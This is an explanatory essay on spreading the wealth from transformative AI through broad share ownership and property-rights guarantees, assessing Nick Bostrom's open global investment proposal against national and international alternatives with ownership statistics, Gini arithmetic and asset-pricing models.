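# Broad share ownership and property-rights guarantees as ways to distribute the gains from transformative AI

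## What does it mean to share the gains from AI through ownership?

Broad share ownership is a proposed way of distributing the wealth that artificial intelligence may create. Transformative AI is AI capable enough to change the whole economy, including by doing most of the work that now earns people a wage. Supporters of broad share ownership expect it to move income from workers to the owners of companies, so they want very many people to own shares before that happens. They often also propose that governments guarantee the owners' property, so that nobody takes the shares away once the companies have become enormously valuable. In 2025, the philosopher Nick Bostrom combined the two proposals in a model he called open global investment.

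### What a share pays, and why automation matters

A share in a company entitles its holder to a fraction of whatever remains after the company has met its costs (wages, suppliers, interest, taxes), and usually to a vote on who sits on the board. This claim matters here because it grows with the company's surplus, although shareholders get nothing if there is no surplus. Contracts fix employees' salaries and lenders' interest in advance, so neither rises much if the company has an unexpectedly good decade.

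The money reaches shareholders in two ways. A company can pay out part of its profit as a dividend, a fixed sum per share. Or it can keep the profit and invest it, which should raise the value of the shares, and shareholders can then sell some at the higher price. Gains in share price can be much larger than dividends. According to Peck and Phillips (2026), in *AI wealth effect*, American households' stock holdings rose from $63 trillion to $74 trillion in the second quarter of 2026. One economist they interviewed attributed the rise to the AI boom and the earnings investors expect from it. But a gain in price becomes income only when shareholders sell, which means giving up later gains on those shares, and the gain can disappear before they sell.

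Economists call earnings from work labour income and earnings from owning things (dividends, interest, rent, profits) capital income. Most households live on labour income. In the second quarter of 2026, US wages and salaries ran at about $13.5 trillion a year and income from assets at about $4.7 trillion (Duprey 2026, *The Richest 1% of Americans Own 88 Times More Stock*). In ImpactAlpha's *Designing broad-based ownership of AI to share power along with wealth*, Delilah Rothenberg, who runs a nonprofit that works with investors on inequality, notes that labour's share of US nonfarm business output fell from 65.8% in 1947, when the official series began, to 54.1% in early 2026. Most of that fall came before AI could do much office work, so it is poor evidence about AI.

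A single job illustrates why we might expect AI to shift income further from labour to capital. Suppose an insurer pays a claims handler $60,000 a year, and an AI service can do the same work for $10,000. If the insurer switches, $60,000 of labour income disappears and the insurer saves $50,000. If it has strong competitors, they will adopt the service too, and premiums will fall until customers have most of the saving. If its competitors are weak, the insurer's shareholders keep the saving as profit. But if only one company sells an AI that can do the job, it can charge close to $60,000 instead of $10,000, and the gain goes to that company's shareholders.

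None of this guarantees that labour income falls in total. The handler may find other work, and people whose work AI complements may earn more, which is roughly how earlier waves of automation turned out. The worry about transformative AI is that it would do the other work as well. A little algebra shows what is at stake for a household. Let Y be total income in the economy and c the part of it that goes to capital. A household that receives a fraction *l* of all labour income and a fraction *k* of all capital income then has

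income = [*l*(1 − c) + *k*c] × Y

If labour's share drops from 54% to 27%, the economy has to double in size before a household with no capital (*k* = 0) gets back to its original income, even if its members keep their jobs. A household whose *k* equals its *l* receives the same fraction of *Y* whatever the value of *c*. Supporters of broad ownership want to bring more households close to that position.

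### Four ways for the gains to reach people

Ownership is one of four ways people can share in the gains from AI. AI can raise wages where it makes workers more productive and employers still need them. It can make goods and services cheaper if competition forces companies to pass on their savings, though this only helps people who have some income to spend. Governments can tax the gains and pay them out as benefits, services or a universal basic income (a regular unconditional payment to everyone). People can also own part of the companies that profit from AI.

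Ownership differs from wages and benefits in that the claim exists before the gain arrives. A shareholder already has a legal right to a fraction of the profits, while a worker needs an employer who still wants her labor, and a benefit claimant needs a government that is willing and able to collect the tax. This also distinguishes shares from profit-sharing schemes, though the current debate tends to lump the two together. An op-ed in Time on the "ownership economy" cites a deal under which Samsung will pay its Korean employees 10.5% of the operating profit from its AI chip business. A bonus of this kind normally ends with the job, whereas a worker who is laid off keeps her shares.

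However, someone who buys AI shares early on the market still pays for the profits that other investors already expect, and does better than an ordinary investor only if profits exceed those expectations. The purchase may still make sense as insurance, since the shares should pay most if wages collapse and AI profits soar. But the people who most need this insurance have the least money to buy it, which is one reason some proposals would give citizens shares outright.

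Taxation and ownership also overlap. Furendal (2024) points out in *Collective ownership of AI* that tax law already gives the state a right to some of the profit from private property. A 25% tax on a company's profits gives the government much the same income as owning a quarter of the shares would, but without the voting rights. A public wealth fund, meaning a publicly controlled fund that holds shares and uses the returns for citizens, falls between the two. It receives its money as a shareholder, but political decisions determine how that money is distributed, as they do for government benefits.

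### Who owns shares now

Most American adults own some stock, but few own much. Gallup's April 2026 survey found that 58% of adults, roughly 156 million people, own stock, down from 62% a year earlier, according to The Motley Fool's *How many Americans own stock?* Gallup counts shares held in a mutual fund or a retirement account such as a 401(k), the usual American workplace savings plan, and most owners hold theirs through such an account. Ownership rises steeply with income. Gallup's *What Percentage of Americans Own Stock?* (2025) reports a rate of 87% in households earning $100,000 or more and 28% in those earning under $50,000.

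Share ownership is far more concentrated by value than by number of owners. In its latest quarterly figures, the US Federal Reserve estimates that the wealthiest 1% of households held 50.9% of corporate equities and mutual fund shares in the second quarter of 2026, while the bottom half held 0.6%, according to International Business Times' *Wall Street Is Trading Near Record Highs* (2026). Duprey puts these holdings at $32.9 trillion and $374 billion, a ratio of 88 to 1. The ratio for total net worth is 14 to 1, so shares are much more unequally distributed than other household wealth, such as houses and savings.

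For the top tenth as a whole the figures run to the first quarter. The Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026) puts the households between the middle and the 90th percentile at 11.6%, and the Federal Reserve then had the bottom half at 1.1%, which leaves about 87% for the top 10%. (The bottom half's apparent drop from 1.1% to 0.6% within one quarter, while the market was soaring, is probably a revision. The Fed combines quarterly totals with a detailed household survey that it runs only every three years, and the estimates can jump when new survey data arrive.)

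The Federal Reserve's *Distributional Financial Accounts* include the equity of privately held corporations in these numbers, so a founder's stake in an unlisted company counts as well as an index fund. The accounts record stock inside 401(k)-type plans under pensions, so the numbers understate what the middle owns. Adding those plans would have a limited effect on the top 1%'s share. The $74 trillion that Peck and Phillips report includes them, and even if households outside the top 1% owned the entire difference between that figure and the Federal Reserve's total, the top 1% would still hold around 44%.

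The past two decades give little reason to expect that ownership will become less concentrated on its own as more people invest. Households between the 50th and 90th percentiles held 21.2% of equities and fund shares in the third quarter of 2002, nearly twice the proportion they hold today. Yet in Gallup's surveys, the proportion of Americans who own any stock is only slightly below its 2001–2007 average of 62%. Counting shareholders is therefore a bad way to measure broad ownership, if that means shares held by a large part of the population and not mainly by founders and wealthy investors.

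Shares also do little yet to support people who no longer earn. In Gallup's *Economy and Personal Finance* (2026), 62% of retirees called Social Security, the state pension, a major source of income, compared with 27% for 401(k)s and similar accounts and 11% for individual stocks or stock funds. These retirees had a whole working life to accumulate capital, in a country where investing is unusually common.

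No statistical agency publishes equivalent accounts for the whole world. The nearest estimate covers all wealth, not only shares. The *World Inequality Report 2022*, by Lucas Chancel, Thomas Piketty and their colleagues, estimates that the richest tenth of adults own 76% of global wealth and the poorest half own 2%. If shares are more concentrated than other wealth worldwide, as they are in the United States, the poorest half own less than 2% of them, and perhaps almost none.

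### From Meade and Kelso to "predistribution"

The idea that automation calls for wider ownership is older than modern AI. The British economist James Meade, who later won a Nobel prize, set it out in 1964 in *Efficiency, Equality and the Ownership of Property*. He imagined an economy so automated that it needed few workers, in which wages were low and a small number of property owners were immensely rich. He thought trade unions could push wages up, but that this would reduce employment. A welfare state could tax the rich to support the poor, but the necessary tax rates would weaken the incentive to work and invest. He put more hope in changing who owned the property. Part of his approach, which he called a "property-owning democracy", was to spread private wealth, for instance through inheritance taxes that reward leaving money to people who have little. The other part was for the state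 to own some of the property and pay everyone a dividend.

Louis Kelso, an American lawyer, had reached a similar diagnosis a few years earlier. In *The Capitalist Manifesto* (1958), written with the philosopher Mortimer Adler, he argued that machines were doing a growing part of production and that workers should therefore earn a growing part of their income as owners of machines. Rich people often buy assets with borrowed money and repay the loan out of what the assets earn, and Kelso thought workers without savings should be able to do the same. In his employee stock ownership plan, or ESOP, a trust borrows to buy shares in the employer, the company's contributions repay the debt, and the shares pass into the employees' accounts. Congress gave such plans a firm legal basis in 1974. ESOPs fit the AI problem awkwardly because they tie a worker's capital to the company that employs him, and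 the companies whose staff lose their jobs to AI may not be the ones whose shares go up.

In 2025, Saffron Huang, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, and Sam Manning of the Centre for the Governance of AI applied this tradition to AI in *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth*. They distinguish redistribution, which corrects incomes after the fact, from "predistribution", which spreads income-producing resources beforehand. Their case for predistribution is largely about timing. By the time mass unemployment creates the political will for a basic income, they argue, the owners of AI may be strong enough to avoid the taxes that would pay for it, and "citizens too weak to demand their share". Workers would have lost the bargaining power they had when employers needed them, and governments that no longer relied on taxing them would have less reason to listen to them. AI is also moving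 quickly enough that this could happen before most people notice.

The argument about leverage is persuasive, but the historical support for share ownership as the remedy is thinner. Huang and Manning's main American precedent is the GI Bill of 1944, which gave veterans education, housing and business loans. Those are investments in skills and homes, and transformative AI would devalue skills. They reply to a version of this worry by saying that if nobody works, people can still own a slice of the AI. Another of their examples, Norway, taxes its oil at 78% and puts the money into a national fund, but they expect taxes to fail in the case of AI. Norway does support their point about timing, because the state asserted its rights over the oil before there was a class of oil magnates to resist it.

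According to the Time op-ed, the idea's sympathisers now include Larry Fink, the head of the asset manager BlackRock, and OpenAI, which has proposed a wealth fund invested in technology companies. But supporters disagree about the form ownership should take. Rothenberg objects that a central fund leaves most people dependent on modest payouts, with no assets of their own and no say in running the companies.

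### Spreading shares and securing them

An obvious objection to Huang and Manning is that if the people who control AI become powerful enough to escape taxation, they might also stop honouring the claims of millions of small shareholders. They could issue themselves so many new shares that existing shares are worth little, or simply never pay a dividend. Small shareholders have some protection because they rely on the same company law and courts as large ones, so a billionaire who weakens those protections puts his own holdings at some risk. But this protection is limited. Furendal observes that managers and executives arguably hold the real control where ownership is widely dispersed, and that some large AI developers have two classes of shares, which leave the founders with most of the votes.

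The other danger is that governments take the shareholders' gains. A government facing mass unemployment and a handful of companies worth more than everything else in the country will want those companies' money. It can get it by nationalising them or by taxing them so heavily that their shares are worth little. Citizens who own shares would then lose along with the founders. They might get the money back as benefits, but they would again depend on the political goodwill that ownership was supposed to make unnecessary. So spreading shares achieves little unless shareholders' property rights are also secure.

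Securing shares without spreading them is arguably worse than the reverse. Based on the Federal Reserve's figures, a guarantee that all present owners will keep whatever AI brings them would give about 87% of its protection to the richest tenth of American households. It would also rule out the most direct way to help everyone else. Such a guarantee would be hard to sustain, too. Most American adults own some stock, but the poorer half of households together own only about 1% of it, and voters with so little to lose have little reason to defend the guarantee if someone proposes breaking it.

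The two aims can also conflict. The quickest way to give shares to people who cannot afford them is to make companies hand some over, but a government that does this will find it harder to convince investors that it will never do so again.

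## What does Nick Bostrom's open global investment proposal ask for?

Bostrom's (2025) *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* avoids that conflict by leaving out the forced transfer. Under open global investment (OGI), people and institutions all over the world buy shares in the companies that develop advanced AI, and governments promise to respect their property. The paper is mainly about how to govern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Bostrom counts as transformative AI once it is capable enough. Spreading the gains is only one of his aims.

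### Five elements and a worked example

In open global investment (OGI), one or more companies develop AGI under five conditions. Investors from many countries can buy shares. The risk of expropriation (a government taking the property, openly or through taxes and rules with the same effect) is low. The companies have stronger internal governance than usual. A government sets rules for responsible development or enters a partnership with the companies. States add whatever international agreements are desirable and feasible.

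Bostrom thinks the world already roughly follows the open global investment model, so his demands are modest. He suggests moving somewhat closer to it and, perhaps more importantly, resisting proposals such as nationalisation that would move the world further from it. He intends the model mainly for the period before full-fledged superintelligence, and expects governance to need more fundamental changes after that.

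Bostrom's example is a single American company, "AGI Corp". It sells shares in an initial public offering (IPO, a company's first sale of shares to the public) on terms that spread the initial ownership widely. Individuals anywhere, public wealth funds and other investment vehicles can buy shares. Foreign governments and their citizens can too, even those of strategic rivals, perhaps up to a limit of 20% for any one country.

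AGI Corp may have several classes of shares with different rights. In Bostrom's illustration, all shareholders share in the profits, but a class A share has one vote, a class B share 10 and a class C share 1,000. Anyone could buy class A. Purchases of the other two might be limited to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI, and founders and other key parties might receive class C. Bostrom says the numbers are only illustrative and that he would ideally like to see votes, as well as profits, spread widely. But with these numbers, if class C made up 1% of the shares and class A the other 99%, class C holders would have 91% of the votes.

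Ideally, charities and other independent organisations that aim to benefit humanity would also own a significant part of AGI Corp. Something like this may be happening at Anthropic, which filed for an IPO in October 2026. According to *You're Going to Own a Piece of AI* (Diamandis, 2026), the company plans a Public Benefit Fund that starts with 5% of its shares, if stockholders approve. The board could add another 2% each time the company's value rises by half above a baseline. Diamandis puts the total intended for public purposes at roughly 20% of the company, including the co-founders' pledges and a programme that matches employees' donations.

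The US government would keep its power to regulate AGI Corp, including the power to block unsafe products and halt the development of more advanced models until the company meets safety standards. But it would give up some of its power to take the company over. It could commit not to nationalise the company, impose special punitive taxes or make foreign shareholders sell. Its leaders would repeat such promises periodically, and the company would use legal devices and data centres abroad to make seizure harder.

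The proposal has changed little since Bostrom published version 1.0 in July 2025. Version 1.11, from August, has the same five elements and twelve provisions for AGI Corp. The main addition is a fifth appendix, in which Bostrom argues that American constitutional protection of property is a firmer basis for foreign participation than a treaty. A new footnote discusses "golden shares", which let their holder veto certain decisions. Bostrom counts a government's golden share as a possible form of soft nationalisation and a weaker version of OGI. Another footnote points out that OGI could make it easier to set up public wealth funds for AI. Such funds could hold shares for people who cannot afford any.

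### One company or several

AGI Corp is an example of OGI-1, the version with a single leading company. Two of its twelve provisions make sense only with a single leader. Under the first, governments help the company get far ahead through subsidies, tax breaks and rules that impede its competitors, for instance by restricting their access to advanced chips. Under the second, the company can buy those competitors while the US waives antitrust enforcement. OGI-N, the version with several leading companies, omits both provisions and is closer to the present situation.

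Bostrom stays neutral between the two versions, and his reasons for each concern safety more than distribution. If AGI is an ordinary general-purpose technology, competition should bring faster progress and lower prices. If it might escape human control, a company with a long lead could pause to test its safeguards with less risk of losing the race than a company with rivals close behind.

However, the choice also affects who gets the money. A monopolist can charge high prices, and the gains go to its shareholders. In OGI-N, companies may compete away a substantial part of their potential profits, so more of the gains go to customers, including those who own no shares. Broad ownership therefore matters less in OGI-N, unless one company wins outright. Bostrom suggests that investors prepare for that case by buying shares in all plausible contenders.

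In his third appendix, Bostrom adds two supports for OGI-N: measures to encourage wide share ownership, and assurances that governments will protect the companies' property rights "even in scenarios of extreme value gain". In such scenarios, a company's value rises so much that its owners hold a substantial part of a country's or the world's wealth. He does not explain the pairing at length, but his discussion of defence contractors makes the reason fairly clear. Those companies protect themselves from the government by lobbying, hiring former officials and placing factories in politically important districts. AI companies could try the same, but they may make far larger profits with far fewer employees, and voters may blame them for mass unemployment. Governments would be most tempted to seize them when their shares were worth most. If that happened, an investor who had bought shares in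 every contender in order to own the eventual winner would lose the gain.

OGI-1 has its own nationalisation risk, because a company that owes its monopoly to the government is badly placed to refuse when the government wants something in return. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, argues that nationalisation usually starts with equity stakes, subsidies, dependence on government contracts and export controls rather than an open seizure. Several of these are close to the help that AGI Corp would get. Bostrom accepts that OGI-1 could turn into a public-private partnership or soft nationalisation, and that shareholders may then need extra safeguards.

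### Why Bostrom builds on property rights

Bostrom's first reason for the proposal is that it relies on existing property and company law. Courts have long applied this law and investors understand it, so he thinks it may hold up better under pressure than an institution designed specially for AGI.

Second, he wants powerful people to own shares, because politicians, wealthy investors and foreign elites who do so have a personal reason to oppose expropriation. OGI therefore welcomes rich and influential shareholders as much as ordinary ones, which can look odd in a proposal for sharing wealth. A thousand senators and billionaires may protect against expropriation better than a million small savers, so OGI could gain this protection without spreading ownership across much of the population.

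The third motive is feasibility. The companies, their investors and the US government would all keep much of what they have, so they are more likely to accept OGI than a plan that displaces them. Private investors can also provide the capital, which may reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

Whether OGI is feasible depends on the alternatives, and Bostrom compares it with three. The first is a national project modelled on the Manhattan Project, in which the US government develops AGI itself. The second is an international laboratory modelled on CERN, the European particle physics organisation. The third is modelled on Intelsat, a treaty organisation that built a global satellite network. Its member countries owned shares, voted roughly in proportion to their investment and earned a return. The most detailed recent version of the Intelsat model, in Forethought's *What an international project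 to develop AGI should look like* (2026), would give the US 52% of the votes.

| Model | Who owns it | Who pays | What happens to other AGI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| National project | One state | Its taxpayers | They continue, probably with more urgency |
| CERN-style body | Member states | Their taxpayers | They continue unless states also agree a ban |
| Intelsat-style body, in Forethought's version | Mostly states; companies and individuals can buy equity without votes | Members and other investors | Members and other states "in good standing" stop training frontier models |
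| OGI | Anyone able to buy shares, including states | Mostly private investors | They continue, unless states agree otherwise or (in OGI-1) suppress them |

Bostrom objects to the two international models mainly because they would take a long time to negotiate and an international staff would find it hard to keep secrets. He concedes that countries might see an official collaboration between governments as more legitimate than an American company. They might also get better tax treatment from an Intelsat-style body, since taxes on a company's profits go mostly to the country where it is incorporated.

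The case for OGI's speed is convincing only for the parts that already exist. Algon (2025), in *Open Global Investment*, a summary of the model and its critics, estimates that OGI would take months to set up and the alternatives years. Listing a company can be that quick, but a law limiting future taxes on AI companies, or permission for China to buy a fifth of the leading one, would need political approval in the US. As Bostrom himself describes, the US already screens foreign investment in companies that matter to its security, and it can block purchases, cap foreign ownership or restrict foreigners' voting rights. Within months, therefore, the US could have only a weaker version of OGI, with a public listing and some supportive statements by officials.

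Some people favour nationalisation for reasons that OGI does not address. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* starts from the possibility that the two companies are useful to many people but never earn investors an adequate return. In that case there would be no extreme gain in value to share, and wide ownership would only spread the losses.

### Is OGI less unequal than a national project?

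Bostrom argues that an American national project would exclude the 95.8% of the world's population who are not American. He is responding to the view that a government project is fairer than a company owned by investors because every citizen has a claim on the government. He supports his argument by comparing Gini coefficients, which measure inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone holds the same amount, to 1, where one person in a very large population holds everything.

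To calculate it, line up everybody from the smallest holding to the largest and plot the fraction of the total that the poorest 10%, 20% and so on hold between them. If *B* is the area under this curve, then

*G* = 1 − 2*B*

Suppose a fraction *p* of the world's people own equal shares of a project and nobody else owns any. The curve stays at zero until it reaches the owners, then rises in a straight line to 1. The area under it is a triangle with base *p* and height 1, so *B* = *p*/2 and *G* = 1 − *p*. With *p* = 0.042, the coefficient is 0.958, which Bostrom rounds to 0.96. He estimates a coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide share ownership and concludes that OGI looks less unequal.

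By the same formula, a Gini of 0.90 to 0.92 is what we would see if 8% to 10% of the world's people owned everything in equal shares. So on Bostrom's numbers, OGI is about as inclusive as a project owned by a population roughly twice that of the United States, which is an improvement but still far from ownership by the whole world.

The lower figure is also doubtful. No standard database measures the Gini coefficient of world share ownership. Bostrom starts from a 2022 estimate of 0.889 for all wealth and raises it a little because share ownership is more concentrated. As evidence, he cites the top 1% of Americans, who own 54% of public equities but only about 35% of total wealth. That gap seems too large for such a small adjustment.

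Suppose the richest 1% of the world's people own 80% of the leading AI companies, the next 9% own 19%, and everyone else owns the remaining 1%. If ownership is equal within each group, the Gini coefficient is 0.96, the same as for the national project. Inequality within the groups would raise it.

Shares held by Americans are more concentrated than that. According to the Federal Reserve's figures, the top tenth of American households own about 87% of them, and those households contain only about 0.4% of the world's people. Ownership of AI companies may well be more concentrated than that of the average company, since founders, early employees and venture investors often keep large stakes. Workplace pension plans, which the Federal Reserve's figures mostly leave out, and foreign public funds spread ownership more widely. Nobody has good enough data to settle how concentrated ownership of AI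 companies is, but I am not confident that OGI has the lower coefficient.

 The comparison is too close, and too dependent on guesses, to carry much weight.

For most of humanity, the choice between OGI and a national project makes almost no difference. People outside the US would own none of a national project, and the poorer half of the world's adults would own close to none of AGI Corp, because they have hardly any money to invest. Mainly well-off people in other countries would do better under OGI. Poorer Americans would do much worse, because the poorer half of the population would own half of an equally shared national project but holds only about 1% of American-owned shares. Bostrom acknowledges that people in poor countries would have very little influence and asks what realistic alternative would give them more. He adds that governments, charities and religious organisations could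 buy shares on their behalf. That could help a great deal, but OGI does not require it.

Bostrom applies the comparison to influence as well as money, but it is weaker for influence. The coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92 measures how unequally shares are owned, whereas class C shares would give most of the votes to a few people. Even where every share has one vote, many people own shares through funds whose managers vote for them. Bostrom notes that three asset managers control about a quarter of the votes in large American companies. He compares them to elected representatives, but most people who save through a fund don't choose it for how it votes.

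Taxes would improve the result for OGI, because Bostrom's coefficient describes ownership before tax, and governments could spend their share of the profit on people who own nothing. OGI permits this as long as the taxes are not confiscatory. In a discussion of the paper, Bostrom gave the example of an extra 10% tax on incomes or capital gains above $1 trillion, and said rates approaching 100% would be incompatible with the model. But if the US collects most of the tax on AGI Corp's profits and spends it at home, the money reaches the same 4.2% of the world's people as a national project would. Taxes on dividends and capital gains in the shareholders' own countries would spread the money further, though mostly among countries that are already rich.

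Giving everyone a small share of the profits would change the coefficient more than the choice between the two models would. If a national project paid a fraction *g* of its profits in equal amounts to every person on Earth, its coefficient would fall to (1 − *g*) × 0.958. Giving away 5% would bring it to 0.91, the middle of Bostrom's range for OGI. If AGI Corp also gave away 5%, its coefficient would fall in the same proportion. Forethought includes a transfer of about this size by reserving 5% of the equity for states in good standing in proportion to their population, and another 5% in equal amounts per country. However, the money would go to governments and might not reach their citizens.

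The comparison also leaves out how the present owners acquired their shares. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who commented on the paper, objects that OGI would reward founders and early investors for work that he believes made a catastrophe more likely.

### Would rival states invest, and would they race less?

Bostrom hopes OGI would also make conflict between states less likely. A government that expects to be shut out of the gains from AGI has strong reasons to build its own or to sabotage the leading country. It would have less to fear from another country developing AGI first if it could buy part of the leading company.

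Owning shares in an American AI company does reduce a rival state's incentive to race. Let *W* be what the state gains if its own project comes first, and *L* what it is left with if the American company does. If the state owns a fraction *s* of the company, and the company would be worth *V* after coming first, the incentive to race falls from *W* − *L* to *W* − *L* − *sV*. This reduction matters a lot if the stakes are mostly financial, but little if the state mainly fears military inferiority or dependence on foreign technology, because dividends do not remove either danger.

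Bostrom largely accepts this. He thinks a country such as China might pursue its own AGI even if it had invested heavily in American companies and trusted the US to respect its property, because the US could still refuse to sell it the most capable systems. He is certain that, as things stand, the chance to invest would not persuade America's rivals to give up their own projects. He claims only that it might make those efforts slightly less urgent or smaller, and that a national project or a closely held private company would give rivals even stronger reasons to compete.

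Even the marginal effect might be small. Bostrom suggests that shareholder votes would give rivals some say over how the company develops the technology, but a country outside the responsible AI framework might be able to buy only class A shares. In the earlier example, where class C makes up 1% of the shares, such a rival with the full 20% stake would have less than 2% of the votes.

The stake is also least reliable when the rival needs it most. American law allows the government to freeze or seize foreign-owned assets during national security crises, as Bostrom mentions in his fifth appendix, and a close race for AGI could easily become one. Critics doubt that the US can make credible promises at all. According to Algon, Bostrom answers that investors still want American financial products such as bonds. That demand is good evidence that investors expect the US to pay its debts, but weaker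 evidence that the US would let a rival keep a large share of the most strategically important company in the world.

Rival states would probably still buy some shares if the US let them, because OGI would not require them to give up anything in return. Their investment would therefore be little evidence that they had slowed their own AI development. Intelsat's history is also discouraging. Its shareholders were states, but the Soviet Union still set up a competing network, Intersputnik, with other socialist countries.

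Forethought's plan explicitly offers states outside the project equity, cheap access to its AI and permission to trade in AI products, but only if they stop training frontier models. This gives them a much stronger reason to stop than OGI does, but they would have to accept a project in which the US can decide most questions alone. OGI could adopt part of this idea, as Bostrom suggests that the US offer countries the right to buy class C shares in return for cooperating on responsible AI.

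Bostrom can also imagine rivals choosing to stop racing if it became overwhelmingly clear that continuing carried an extreme risk of losing control of superintelligence. Fear of the technology would then be their main reason to stop, though a stake in the American company might make the decision easier to defend at home.

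## How much would a share stake bring each person?

OGI leaves most people to buy their own shares, an option Bostrom says is open to "everybody with enough financial assets to buy stocks". But a share someone buys adds much less to their wealth than one they are given, even though both pay the same dividends.

### Buying shares and receiving them free

Suppose an AI company has a 10% chance of developing transformative AI, in which case it will be worth $91 billion, and a 90% chance of ending up worth only $1 billion. Its average value, in billions, is

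0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 91 = 10

If investors agree on these odds and care only about the average outcome, the company sells for $10 billion. Someone who buys $1,000 of its shares ends up with $9,100 if the boom happens and $100 otherwise. She will probably lose most of her money, but on average she gets back the $1,000 she paid.

Someone who receives the same shares as a gift is $1,000 better off on average, and still has $100 if AI disappoints. But somebody else bears the cost. If a company with 90 shares issues 10 more as a gift to the public, its existing owners' stake in the $10 billion company falls from 100% to 90%, so they lose $1 billion. If the government buys the shares for the public instead, taxpayers pay. A grant therefore redistributes wealth, while a purchase at a fair price only changes how the buyer's wealth depends on what happens with AI.

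A buyer can still expect to profit if the market underestimates the chance of the boom. If the true chance is 20%, the company's expected value is $19 billion, and someone who buys at a $10 billion valuation can expect to nearly double her money. But if the true chance is 5%, the expected value is $5.5 billion, and she should expect to lose almost half.

Buying shares also can't improve everyone's position relative to everyone else. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) models an economy in which AI labour goes to households in proportion to their wealth, which gives them a reason to save more before it arrives. But if every household increases its wealth by half, each gets the same proportion of the AI labour as before.

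### Shares as insurance against lost wages

Buying shares that bring no gain on average can still make sense if wages fall during the boom. Suppose a worker would lose $25,000 a year for 20 years in the boom, or $500,000 in total. Each dollar she puts into the company above gains $8.10 if the boom comes, so she needs about $62,000 of shares to cover the loss. But there is a nine in ten chance that the boom doesn't come, in which case she keeps her wages but loses about $56,000 of her savings, more than most people who depend on their wages could afford.

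If many people want this insurance, its price also rises. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen 2026), a paper that AI agents mostly wrote to Chen's specification, models this effect. In its main example, a sudden advance in AI raises total consumption by half but halves the typical household's share of it, so the household consumes 25% less. AI companies' dividends grow faster than the economy, which makes their shares a partial hedge (an investment that pays when something else goes wrong). If the annual chance of such an advance is 0.1%, AI shares sell for 10.4 times their yearly dividend and other shares for 9.8 times. At 1%, the multiples are 26.5 and 13.3. The gap narrows if the advance might also kill everyone, because shares can't insure people against extinction.

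The household pays this premium because money matters more to it when it is poorer. With the degree of risk aversion Chen assumes, an extra dollar is worth 0.75⁻⁴, or about 3.16 times as much, after consumption has fallen by 25%. Applied to the company in the first example, and ignoring interest, the highest price that such a household would accept for a small stake values the company at

(0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3.16 × 91) / (0.9 + 0.1 × 3.16) ≈ 24

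billion dollars, although its average value is still 10. At that price the boom pays less than fourfold, and the buyer loses more than half her money on average. People who insure their houses also lose money on average, though usually not nearly as much.

However, the price could also be lower than the average value. Investors who already own many AI shares will be rich in a boom, when an extra dollar will matter less to them, so they will want a discount for taking on more of the same risk. If these investors set the price, workers can insure themselves cheaply. Two other models support this possibility, since in both AI raises the equity premium, the extra return that investors require for holding shares instead of safe bonds. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) estimates an increase of about 3 percentage points. In *AGI Could Lower Interest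 Rates* (2026), the premium rises from 6% to over 20%. The richest tenth of American households own most of the shares that Americans hold, so assuming that investors with large holdings set the price seems at least as realistic as Chen's assumption that the typical household does.

Even if shares were cheap insurance, they would not fully protect workers. Founders and early investors hold much of the AI capital privately, and some of the companies that will displace workers may not exist yet, so Chen's household cannot buy enough of the right shares. Wages could also fall while competition wipes out AI profits. And in an ordinary recession, perhaps one that starts with a crash in AI shares, workers could lose their savings and their jobs at the same time.

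How well shares work as insurance also depends on a person's job. *A simple point about diversification* (2026) suggests that the AI risks in people's portfolios and careers may partly offset each other. For employees of AI companies, the two risks add up instead, because their salary, career and shares may all depend on the same market story (Fortune, 2026). Share ownership is also often concentrated among people who need the insurance least. According to Fortune, baby boomers own 54% of US stocks, and many of them have already retired and have no wages to lose. Entry-level workers face the greatest risk from AI, and job postings for them have fallen by nearly 35% since January 2023.

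### Do markets already expect transformative AI?

Whether buyers get a bargain depends on how much of the possible boom is already in the price. A standard formula for the price of a share is

*P* = *D* / (*i* + *x* − *g*)

where *D* is next year's dividend, *i* the interest rate on safe bonds, *x* the extra return investors require for risk, and *g* the rate at which they expect dividends to grow. With a dividend of $1, interest at 3%, a risk premium of 5% and growth of 4%, the share costs $25. If investors raise their growth forecast to 6% and nothing else changes, the price doubles to $50. But if faster growth also raises the interest rate by two points, the price stays at $25.

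This makes share prices hard to interpret. *Interest Rates and Equity Valuations* separates changes in real interest rates (rates after inflation) into those that come from expected growth, from risk and from "pure discounting", which is how much investors prefer money now to money later for other reasons. Only changes from pure discounting pass through fully to share prices. Investors could therefore expect an enormous boom without the market as a whole looking especially expensive, so economists have looked at bonds.

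Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that real interest rates should rise if investors expect transformative AI soon. People who expect to be much richer or dead in a few years have little reason to save, so borrowers have to offer more interest to attract lenders. A common approximation of the real interest rate multiplies the growth rate by a number, often between 1 and 2, for how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer, then adds a rate for their impatience. Growth of 30% a year would then mean interest rates above 30%. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* arrives at a rate of about 35%.

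Actual rates are nowhere near that. In a March 2026 interview, the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, Halperin put the 30-year real rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years but within the historical range. He concluded that markets do not confidently expect growth of around 30% within the next few decades, but said it would be hard to tell from interest rates whether they expect 5%. In an earlier post, Chow and colleagues explained low rates by saying that either transformative AI is a long way off or markets are badly wrong about it. If markets are wrong, AI shares might be a bargain.

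More recent work makes the evidence from interest rates less clear. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, examined US government bonds around 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields (the returns bonds offer at their current prices) fell, on average by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for weeks. Under the simple theory, yields should have risen if good news about AI made investors expect faster growth. The fall was concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected general AI sooner. The statistical evidence for the fall is fairly strong for the 15 trading days on either side of a release and weaker for 30.

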